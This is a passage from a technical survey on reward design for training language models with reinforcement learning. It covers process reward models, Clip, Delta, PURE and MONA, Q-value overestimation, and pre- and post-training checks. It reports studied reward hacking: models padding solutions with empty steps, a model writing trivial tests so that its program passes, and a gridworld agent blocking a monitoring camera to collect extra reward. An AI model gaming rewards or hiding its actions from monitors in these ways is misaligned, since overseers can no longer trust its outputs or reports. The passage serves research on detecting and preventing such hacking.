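The shaped reward gave feedback at every step without changing the optimal strategy. Models trained with it averaged 0.752, compared with 0.710 for models trained with the one-step process reward. In a separate sample of 256 tasks, the optimal policy averaged 0.770 and the one-step policy 0.716.

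The models trained with the one-step reward encoded the information in the clues about as well as the outcome-trained models. A linear readout recovered the four candidates' probabilities from their internal activations almost as accurately. But the two groups used this information differently. Raising the number of remaining tool calls from two to four substantially changed the outcome-trained models' choices but hardly affected those of the models trained with the one-step reward.

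Adjusting the scoring formula did not fix the one-step reward. Wu and colleagues tried twelve versions with different weights for confidence and evidence on a broader set of 4,096 histories. Every version violated the criterion, with violation rates from 37.6% to 52.4% of the histories.

Giving each action credit for later scores did fix the problem. The experiment used a fixed scoring formula that weighed the evidence correctly, and varied only the discount γ on later scores. The histories are again those where the two policies disagree, so by construction they all violate the criterion at γ = 0.

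| Discount γ | Violations among 1,024 histories | Agrees with the optimal policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 836 | 21.0% | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 482 | 49.0% | 0.737 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 84.3% | 0.748 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 0.750 |

The learned behaviour changed along with the number of violations, which also illustrates why the discounts must match. The score for a tool call is the confidence after the call minus the confidence before it, with no γ applied, so the scores cancel along a path only when γ = 1. On the broader set of histories, 24 violations remained at γ = 0.95 and disappeared only at 0.99. A test on too few histories could therefore approve a reward that still fails on others.

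The contrast between outcome and one-step rewards also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model given the task in ordinary English. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between its action probabilities and those of each reference policy, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After outcome training, the model was closer to the optimal policy (0.131) than to the one-step policy (0.191). After one-step training, it was closer to the one-step policy (0.114) than to the optimal policy (0.268). This pattern held when they reworded the task in ways the model hadn't seen. They did not test the shaped reward on this model.

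These experiments support the criterion for policy gradient with exact, hand-written rewards and a mask that blocks illegal actions. They don't test Q-learning, where errors can spread through the Bellman target, or show how much error a step reward can tolerate. Wu and colleagues added a small disturbance to the shaped reward, but they put it inside the potential, so it cancelled along every path. An error of the same size in the step rewards might not cancel, and if the agent repeated a loop, the error could add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

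## Step rewards from a learned scorer or an overseer

The legality penalty depends on a rule that can check every step, but no such rule exists for a step like "by symmetry, the two areas are equal" in a written solution. Designers instead train a model to score such steps or have an overseer (a person or another model) judge them. The scorer and the overseer both make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores can learn to earn reward from those mistakes.

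### What a process reward model learns

A *process reward model* (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution, then outputs a score for the latest step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the meaning of the score depends on the training labels. A PRM trained on correctness labels estimates whether the step itself is right, while one trained on value labels estimates how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there.

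People can supply correctness labels, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step mathematical solutions. Value labels need only the right final answer to each problem. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

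This test is lenient. Even if each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, the step passes 57% of the time. Useless steps, such as restating the problem, also pass because they don't stop the model from solving it afterwards. Human labelers can approve a restatement too, since it contains no error.

According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, process reward models (PRMs) are often better than outcome-based scorers at choosing among several finished solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. One reason, according to Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, is that training moves the model's text further from the examples the scorer learned from, so the scorer has to extrapolate. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats PRM scores as proxies unless they are calibrated against what happens when the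 model continues from the scored step or takes a different one.

### Why adding up the scores rewards padding

Gao and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They gave a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and added the PRM's score for each step. Leaving aside a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a solution with K steps earned

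$$5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

where each score r_k lies between 0 and 1. Six extra steps with a score of 0.9 add 5.4, which is more than the model gets for solving the problem.

With value labels, adding up the step scores also counts the same success repeatedly. If the chance of reaching the right answer is 0.9 after each of ten steps, the scores add up to 9, although the solution can succeed only once.

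The first experiment trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. Reinforcement learning with only the reward for correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the PRM's scores added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training problems and kept falling in later passes.

The solutions had become long sequences of very short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 but contained no mathematics. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score increases the sum, and the whole text earned 146.42.

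To check that the scorer was at fault, Gao and colleagues padded a reference solution themselves, by adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step in the middle. Both changes greatly increased the total score. Some padded solutions still scored higher than the original under two common remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed amount for each step.

### Clip and Delta

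Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. *Clip* chooses a threshold η and replaces each score by

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

With η = 0.9, scores of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.95 become 0, −0.2 and 0. An extra step can no longer add reward, and a nonsense step that scored 0.2 now subtracts 0.7. This resembles the legality penalty, but with a learned score instead of the rule.

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step receives only the reward for the answer, and the step before it keeps its full score:

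$$r'_k=r_k-r_{k+1}\ \text{ for } k<K-1,\qquad r'_{K-1}=r_{K-1},\qquad r'_K=0$$

If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the new rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. From any of the first three steps onwards, the new rewards add up to that step's original score (0.9, 0.6 or 0.8). A step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps.

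Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order and lacks its guarantee. Shaping terms add up to a number that the model's next choice can't change, whereas Delta's terms add up to the score of the step the model is about to choose. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, the model earns more on average by choosing a step that scores 1 point more than another, even if that step lowers the chance of a correct answer by almost 20 percentage points. If a useless step scores 0.98, a useful one scores 0.93, and both leave the same chance of success, the useless step still earns more under Delta, but only by 0.05. Under the plain sum, it would add the full 0.98 to the total.

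The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH when it always writes the most likely token and when it samples from its probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer and raw PRM scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
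| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The corrections prevented the collapse, but the PRM then contributed little. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most likely next token, using both corrections changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.68 percentage points compared with rewarding only correct answers. With sampling, the gains were more consistent, at 0.4 to 1.8 points.

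### Replacing the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the hacking to summing step rewards. Designers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions commonly judge each one by its lowest-scoring step, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole solution. The paper's method, PURE, applies the same rule in training.

The example below uses invented scores, which can be negative for incorrect steps. The restatements repeat the problem in other words.

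| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Five restatements, then the correct solution | 0.8 five times, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Five restatements, then a wrong solution | 0.8 five times, 0.7, −0.4, 0.3 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| One restatement and nothing else | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution scores higher than the short correct one. If the score is instead the lowest step reward, padding doesn't raise it, and good steps can't make up for the wrong one.

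The two rules also assign credit differently within a response. In the padded wrong solution, the sum credits the first restatement with 4.6 for everything that follows, and the incorrect step with only −0.1. PURE gives −0.4 to every step up to and including the incorrect one, and 0 to the step after it.

However, the minimum ranks the single restatement above the correct solution, because a response can avoid low scores by leaving out the difficult steps. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer would fix the ranking in this example by raising the correct solution's total to 1.5.

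In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

The training program then adds up the weighted scores as usual. As T approaches 0, the sum approaches the lowest score, but Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which still rewards padding somewhat. With the scores in the table, the correct solution earns 0.54. Adding five restatements raises this to 0.58, and adding a hundred would raise it to 0.74.

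### Three ways of hacking the scorer

Cheng and colleagues observed three patterns of hacking. In the first, the model wrote about how it would approach the problem but never solved it. One training example had three of these preparatory steps followed by six solution steps, some of them incorrect. Summing the step rewards made the preparation more likely and the incorrect steps less likely, so the model could increase its reward by stopping before the solution.

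In the second pattern, the model put its whole answer into one step. This came from the *baseline*, an average over other responses to the same problem that policy-gradient methods subtract to reduce noise. Cheng and colleagues had subtracted an average step score once for every step, so solutions with more steps had more subtracted. Calculating the baseline per token instead removed this bias.

In the third, the model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though nothing followed them. The minimum doesn't prevent this, as the single restatement in the table shows.

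### How well the minimum works

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum of step rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

Training with the minimum and PRM rewards alone raised accuracy to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct answers. On one benchmark, methods that used the PRM also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates. But the PRM-only run collapsed too, at update 270, when the PRM-based reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, which a designer would have no reliable way to find without correct answers to test against.

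Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the average was about 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for rewarding only correct answers. The gain was spread more evenly on Qwen2.5-7B, where the average over the same four benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 44.5%.

Checking the final answer doesn't catch every hack. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward model's scores, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365. A few long, highly repetitive responses had reached the right answer and earned the full reward, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself. Withholding the reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

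*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) tested PURE's minimum with two different scorers. One was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and the other learned from the same solutions without those labels, using a language model's own probabilities that each step was correct. With the human-labelled scorer, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. The scorer without human labels was more resistant to hacking, but the models sometimes hacked it too. How long the minimum delays hacking may therefore depend heavily on the scorer.

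*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that edit video with software tools. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result, like the models that prepared for a problem without solving it. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The scorer could then guide early learning without the agent being trained to raise its score for the rest of training.

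### What carries over to Q-learning

All of these studies used policy-gradient methods, so the following claims about Q-learning are derived rather than experimentally tested. Q-learning should be at least as prone to padding. Suppose a useless step scores 0.8 and leaves the model in an equivalent position, where it can write another. At γ = 0.9, repeating such steps forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, more than the reward of 5 for a correct answer. Without a discount or a length limit, the value has no upper bound. The Bellman backup can also raise the estimated value of padding before the model has written a long padded text.

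Clip works with Q-learning without any changes because each clipped reward depends only on the text so far and the new step. No clipped reward is positive, so padding with extra steps can't increase the total.

Delta needs more care, because its reward depends on a step that the model has yet to choose. Write h for the text so far, k for the next step and r(h,k) for its score, counting the last step's score as 0. If k* is the step with the highest Q-value after hk, the target for a step before the last is

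$$r(h,k)-r(hk,k^{*})+Q(hk,k^{*})$$

The subtracted score and the Q-value must belong to the same step k*, so that the subtraction leaves only the expected reward for the answer.

The minimum needs a different backup. Let M(h,k) be the lowest score from step k onwards if the model continues as well as possible. For the last step, M is that step's score. For any earlier step,

$$M(h,k)=\min\Big(r(h,k),\ \max_{k'}M(hk,k')\Big)$$

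This works because adding a step to a text is deterministic. The current score is the same for every continuation, so the best continuation is the one whose lowest score is highest. If the environment responded at random, as a website might, the method would also have to track the lowest score so far in order to average the minimum over possible responses.

If legal steps score 0 and illegal steps score −1 on the five-node map (S → A → B → T, with a dead end at D), S→A has a value of 0 because the model can reach T without an illegal step. S→B has a value of −1 because the jump is illegal, and S→D has a value of −1 because every token after D is illegal. Reaching T later can't make up for an illegal jump, however small the penalty. But in Blocksworld every legal move has a value of 0, as with the legality penalty alone, so taking the minimum still requires a separate reward for reaching the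 goal.

With this backup, if a step scores p and returns to the same state, a starting estimate above p also falls to p, whereas the undiscounted sum can keep a high estimate forever. The backup does not protect against the third hack. A reply of "Thank you" with a score of 0.8 ends the text, so Q-learning can learn its value directly, while the value of a correct solution has to spread back from its last step.

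### Hacks that take several steps

Clip and PURE limit how scores accumulate. Delta removes credit for later scores, but the reward for the final answer still flows back to earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", stops all later reward from flowing back. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which obtaining the reward requires a combination of at least two steps.

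Such hacks are difficult to prevent because the first step may look harmless. An overseer who checks each step separately may approve it, and training then reinforces it because of the reward that comes later. MONA removes this reinforcement. In place of the best Q-value in the next state, the target contains the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

$$\text{target}=r^{I}+r^{A}$$

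Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The model learns as if γ were 0, so any planning for the future has to come from the overseer. In Q-learning, this removes the maximum term from the Bellman target.

On the five-node map, the hackable reward gives 1 for any arrival at T. With ordinary Q-learning and γ = 0.9, the illegal jump from S to B is worth 0.9 because the next step reaches T, while the correct step from S to A is worth 0.81. If an overseer gives an approval of 0.8 to each step of the valid plan and 0 to every other step, then under MONA S→A is worth 0.8 and S→B is worth 0, so the two-step hack no longer beats the correct step. The direct jump from S to T still does, because it earns an immediate reward of 1.

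Removing the maximum would also prevent Q-value bias, since no estimate would spread from one state to another. But the overseer would then have to judge which nodes can reach the target.

### The test-writing study

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash on a two-step programming task. The model first wrote ten tests for a Python problem. A fixed language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character.

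The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because Gemini could already solve most of them, the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt probably affected how the model explored and learned. They trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program could influence how the model wrote the tests. The score for the tests served as the approval.

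After about 500 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. This passed every test and was eight characters shorter than calling Python's sorting function, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the model wrote programs that returned a fixed value.

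The models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests they never saw. For the sorting problem, the model called the sorting function. It still had no direct reward for covering the whole problem, but the tests it wrote remained useful because it gained nothing by making them easier to pass.

### The camera gridworld

A second study varied how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent pushes two boxes toward a hole on a 4 × 4 grid monitored by a camera. It earns 1 for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends after 50 moves or when the camera detects a box falling in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can get both in by first blocking the camera's view with one of them. All 50 moves subtract only 0.5, so the second box always adds more reward than the extra moves take away.

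Farquhar and colleagues solved this task by *value iteration*, which applies the same maximising backup as Q-learning to every state, here without a discount. Starting from values of zero, they applied the backup M times. Each backup spreads reward by one move, so an agent with M = 1 optimises reward for only the current move, as in MONA, while an agent with M = 50 optimises reward over the whole episode. To calculate the approval, they found the best policy under a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for the second box, and computed that policy's expected future reward from each state.

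With perfect approval, the agent with M = 1 pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. The longer the horizon, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with considerable noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

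In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the horizon could safely be longer when the hack took more steps. To use this to choose M, a designer would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes. Even with a short horizon, an agent can still hack if it takes the first step for some other reason and then finds the rest within its horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from their published data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. In another PPO experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train a policy that always hacked until it behaved as intended, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

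The perfect approval came from solving the task with a correct reward. A designer who had that reward could train on it directly, so the experiment shows what MONA can do with good foresight but not how to obtain that foresight.

### The limits of approval

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For a language model, a step might be one reply or one tool call.

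MONA also misses good plans that the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer with the same doubts would have withheld approval, so MONA would probably not have learned the move. On the five-node map, an overseer who doesn't know about the road from A to B would see no reason to approve S→A, while ordinary Q-learning could learn that the route works.

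But the overseer doesn't have to be the best possible planner. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward some expert would obtain after each step, a perfectly optimised MONA policy earns at least as much as that expert. The agent can improve on each of the expert's decisions, even though it values each step by how well the expert would do afterwards.

The approval must not depend on the observed results of the agent's actions. If an overseer approves the jump to B because the path S B T reached the target, the later reward again influences the earlier step, and the agent is rewarded for the two-step hack. If the approval equals the highest Q-value in the next state, the training target becomes the ordinary Bellman target without a discount.

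Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between these extremes. The safest but most restrictive overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help. An overseer could instead consult a prediction market, but traders who foresee that a hack will earn reward may give it a high price without disclosing that it is one. The rule also excludes many automatically trained PRMs. For example, the labels in Gao and colleagues' study came from continuing each solution and checking the answer.

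Heath tested learned approval in the camera gridworld. One model predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best reported agent never hacked, but it did what the designer intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little chance to learn the longer hack that uses two boxes, so we can't tell from these runs whether learned approval would still prevent hacking in a capable agent.

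## Testing a reward and separating its faults from value errors

A trained model can write invalid plans because the reward makes them worth more than valid ones, or because its Q-values are wrong despite a sound reward. On the five-node map (S → A → B → T, with a dead end at D) with γ = 0.9, a model with perfect Q-values will jump straight from S to T if every arrival at T gives a reward of 1. If the reward also subtracts 1 for each illegal step, the correct step from S is worth 0.81 and the jump to B is worth −0.1, so a model that still jumps to B must have a wrong Q-value.

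More accurate Q-values can't fix a reward given for any arrival at T, because the jump earns the most under that reward. With the sound reward, the designer has to find out why the estimate is wrong. One possible cause is the collapse to equal values described earlier, in which the Bellman target omits whether the previous steps were legal. Another is random error, which the maximum in the Bellman target turns into systematic error.

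### How the maximum inflates Q-values

Suppose a node has four correct next moves, each with a true Q-value of 1, and each estimate is either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the four averages 1.0875, because it is 0.9 only when all four are too low, which happens one time in 16, and 1.1 otherwise. The Bellman target for a move into this node uses that maximum, so it is too high by 0.0875 on average, an error called *overestimation*.

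In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculate its size for m equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The largest error is below x only if all m errors are, which has probability ((1 + x)/2)^m. The average of the largest error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \epsilon_a\big]=\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

For errors of up to 0.1, the excess is 0.06 with four actions and 0.098 with 100. Even if the errors aren't independent, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)) when the errors across a state's m actions add up to zero and their mean square is C.

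Backups pass the excess on to earlier nodes. If a plan goes through ten nodes like the one above, each with fresh errors, and there is no discount, every node adds at least 0.0875. The highest Q-value at the first node then averages about 1.9 or more, although no path can earn more than 1.

The excess does harm because it varies between moves from the same node, depending on how many good moves lie along each route. Suppose one valid plan takes three steps and another takes four. At γ = 0.9, their first moves are worth 0.81 and 0.729. If the longer plan's second node offers ten equally good moves, each estimated 0.1 too high or too low, the maximum there is too high by almost 0.1. The first move of the longer plan then has a target of about 0.9 × (0.81 + 0.1) = 0.82, so it looks better than the first move of the shorter plan.

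The errors can arise even in a deterministic environment. Path-finding with the process reward is deterministic, and a table that stored each Q-value separately would converge to the exact values. But a Transformer's logits share weights, so correcting one can make others less accurate. Van Hasselt and colleagues produced the same upward bias without any randomness by fitting curves to exact values at a limited number of points.

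They also measured overestimation in DQN, a program that combines Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari video games. DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell when the overestimates began. In Pong it played optimally despite a slight overestimate, so the error does not always change the agent's choices.

### Double Q-learning

*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of Q-values, learned from different experiences. One set chooses the best next move, and the other supplies its value. In the notation of the training loss, the target for the first set is

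$$R+f_2(i,k)\big[\arg\max_{k'}f_1(i,k)[k']\big]$$

and the roles are reversed when training the second set. In the example with four moves, the first set tends to choose a move that it overestimates. The second set has independent errors, so its estimate of that move is still 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, and the target averages 1.

Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, uses an older copy of the network as the second set of Q-values. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, it raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. However, the older copy tends to make errors similar to the current network's. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of Q-values and used values from each set in the other's targets. This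 reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

Reducing overestimation didn't always improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two sets separate networks, the agent often underestimated instead. Also separating their stored experiences lowered the estimates further, but performance dropped substantially.

Double Q-learning can't correct a bad reward because both sets learn from it. If any arrival at T earns 1, both will rank the illegal jump first. Double Q-learning also doesn't remove Q-value bias under the outcome reward. The target for a move to k still doesn't depend on the node the model came from, so it can't distinguish a legal move from an illegal one. If both sets give every move except the one to the goal the same sufficiently high value, neither will change on average.

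### Conservative Q-learning

Errors are harder to correct when the model learns only from stored paths. If all of those paths are valid, the jump from S to B never occurs in training. A mistaken Q-value of 3 for that jump may then persist and enter other targets through the maximum. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that lowers high Q-values unless they belong to actions in the data. For a stored move from j to k, the loss in their main version becomes

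$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{k'}e^{f(i,j)[k']}-f(i,j)[k]\Big)+\tfrac12\big(f(i,j)[k]-\text{target}\big)^2$$

where α is the strength of the penalty. When the Q-values are logits, the term in large brackets is the negative log-probability of the stored move, which is the usual loss for imitating examples. Conservative Q-learning for a language model is therefore Q-learning plus imitation.

Suppose the stored move at S is A, and the logits are 1 for A, 2 for the untested jump to B and 0 for each of the other three tokens. The softmax probabilities are then 0.21 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.08 for each of the other three. The penalty pushes A's logit up with strength 0.79α and B's down with strength 0.56α. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the Bellman error keeps the values of stored actions near their targets, so the penalty mainly lowers the values of actions that aren't stored.

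Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the learned value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value. The proof assumes that every action could appear in the data, but illegal moves never appear in a set of valid paths. In one test with a simulated hopping robot, conservative Q-learning underestimated the return by 43. A common alternative, taking the lowest estimate from several networks, overestimated it by about 3.7 million with two networks and 24,000 with twenty.

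The penalty also makes the agent's performance depend on the quality of the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that performance on two simulated movement tasks fell as the share of random data grew. Paths from a weak planner could cause the same problem.

A conservative penalty, which pushes the model to imitate stored paths, can hide a fault in the reward. If any arrival at T earns 1 but all the stored paths are valid, a strong penalty may keep the model from making an invalid jump to T. The jump still has a higher value, and the model may learn it if training later continues on its own paths with a weaker penalty. If the stored paths already contain the jump, the penalty raises its logit too. Implicit Q-learning for language models also uses a conservative penalty, so it can hide faults in the same way.

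### Checks before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training anything. The first step is to write down the complete reward, including the discount and the rules for ending a text, and solve a small task exactly. Four-block Blocksworld, for example, has 73 arrangements, so a table covering every combination of target, current arrangement and next arrangement has about 389,000 Q-values, which an ordinary computer can compute quickly.

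Solving the task twice, with different states, separates reward faults from one kind of value error. The first solution uses the whole text as the state and shows which plans the reward favours. For rewards that depend only on legality and the goal, the current node and a flag for any earlier illegal step can replace the whole text. The second solution uses only the information that the model's Q-values depend on, which in Wang et al. is the target and the current node. The table shows the best first move on the five-node map at γ = 0.9. As before, half of the paths ending in B→T are valid when the state omits the history.

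| Reward | Whole text as state | Target and current node only | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any arrival at T | T, illegal | T, illegal | Reward |
| 1 for a valid path to T | A, correct | B, illegal | Q-values |
| 1 for any arrival, −0.1 per illegal step | T, illegal | T, illegal | Reward |
| 1 for any arrival, −1 per illegal step | A, correct | A, correct | None found |

The next step is to compare the best moves with the valid ones at every node. A graph search can find the valid moves independently of the reward. This is the action-set criterion from the section on progress rewards, and a tie between a valid move and an invalid one counts as a failure. The comparison should leave out texts that already contain an illegal step, because no continuation can make them valid. In Blocksworld every legal move can still lead to the goal, so a designer who wants short plans should instead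 compare the best moves with those on shortest plans.

The tool-selection experiments by Wu and colleagues support these two steps, but they used policy gradient, so they don't show how well the comparison predicts the outcome of Q-learning.

The designer should then look for profitable loops. Without a discount, the designer can compute the highest total reward possible in at most one move, two moves, three moves and so on. If that total still rises after as many moves as there are states, some loop increases it each time round. This test misses loops that earn exactly 0, but repeating the exact calculation with every Q-value starting at 3 can reveal them, because the inflated values stay in place. With a discount, the exact solution already compares the value of looping with that of finishing.

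To test for illegal shortcuts, the designer can compare the total reward of the best valid plan with that of the best plan containing an illegal step. The valid plan has to score higher, and the margin should exceed the value errors likely to remain after training, which is hard to achieve for long plans with a strong discount. These searches for loops and shortcuts follow from the definition of total reward, not from experiments on language models.

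Tests on a small task can also miss faults that appear in longer plans. At γ = 0.9, for example, a penalty of 0.5 is enough for four-block Blocksworld but not for ten-step plans. The designer should therefore test the longest plans expected in use, or calculate the required penalty for them separately.

Published rewards can fail much simpler tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars and found several common faults. The reviewers tried to document the reward and task completely for ten of the papers, and typically needed detailed correspondence with the original researchers to do so. Terms added to a reward later need checking too, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each extra shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

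A learned scorer is harder to examine because it has no explicit formula to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency methods, which estimate how strongly each part of an input affects the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, but the methods often highlighted irrelevant changes in reward. A more direct test is to score plans with known faults, as Gao and colleagues did when they padded correct solutions with nonsense.

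### Checks during and after training

If the reward passes, the designer can train a model on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends recording every complete attempt, each component of its reward, and any flags for suspicious behaviour. For a planner, the components would be the goal reward, the legality penalty and any progress bonus. The total reward alone is a poor warning because it also rises when the model exploits the reward.

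Saved copies of the model can show when a problem began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that finds a suspicious pattern in a training run's outputs and narrows down when it first appeared. Someone who compares only the first and last copies may mistake the time when a hack became obvious for the time when it started. The agent succeeded in three case studies, mainly with hacks that left visible traces such as fixed wording or templates. An illegal step or a repeated node should be at least as easy to trace, because a program can find it exactly.

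The designer next compares predicted value with the reward obtained. The model should write the highest-logit token at every step, as the Bellman target assumes. For each step, the designer takes the Q-value of the chosen move and subtracts the total reward that followed, using the same discount as in training, then averages the differences. Nagarajan and colleagues measured overestimation this way on Atari games, and van Hasselt and colleagues made a similar comparison. Applying this method to language-model planning is an inference from those results.

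A predicted value of 1 and an obtained reward of 0 indicate a value error. If both are 1 but the plan is invalid, the model has predicted the reward correctly, so the reward is at fault. A small average difference between value and reward doesn't guarantee that the model ranks moves correctly, because this comparison covers only the moves it chose. On a small task, the designer can also compare all the Q-values with the exact values.

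A *plan validator*, a program such as VAL, needs to check validity separately. It simulates the plan and checks every action as well as the goal, so it rejects a plan with an illegal action even if the final state is correct. Simulation is a well-established way to judge finished plans.

The validator should be independent of the program that computes the reward. If both read the same list of roads, and that list wrongly includes one from S to B, both will accept S B T. The designer can test the validator with plans already known to be valid or invalid. On the five-node map, it should accept S A B T and reject S B T, S D T and the unfinished plan S A B. For longer plans, the designer can make more test cases by deleting a step or swapping two steps in a valid plan, although some altered plans may still be valid.

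The validator should also report unreadable plans separately from invalid ones. *RLAR* (2026) describes three models, each trained with a different learned reward, that scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Manual inspection showed that they had put their answers in the format of another benchmark. Someone who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that the models had lost the ability to do arithmetic. The validator should also record plan length, because a plan with many wasted moves can still be valid.

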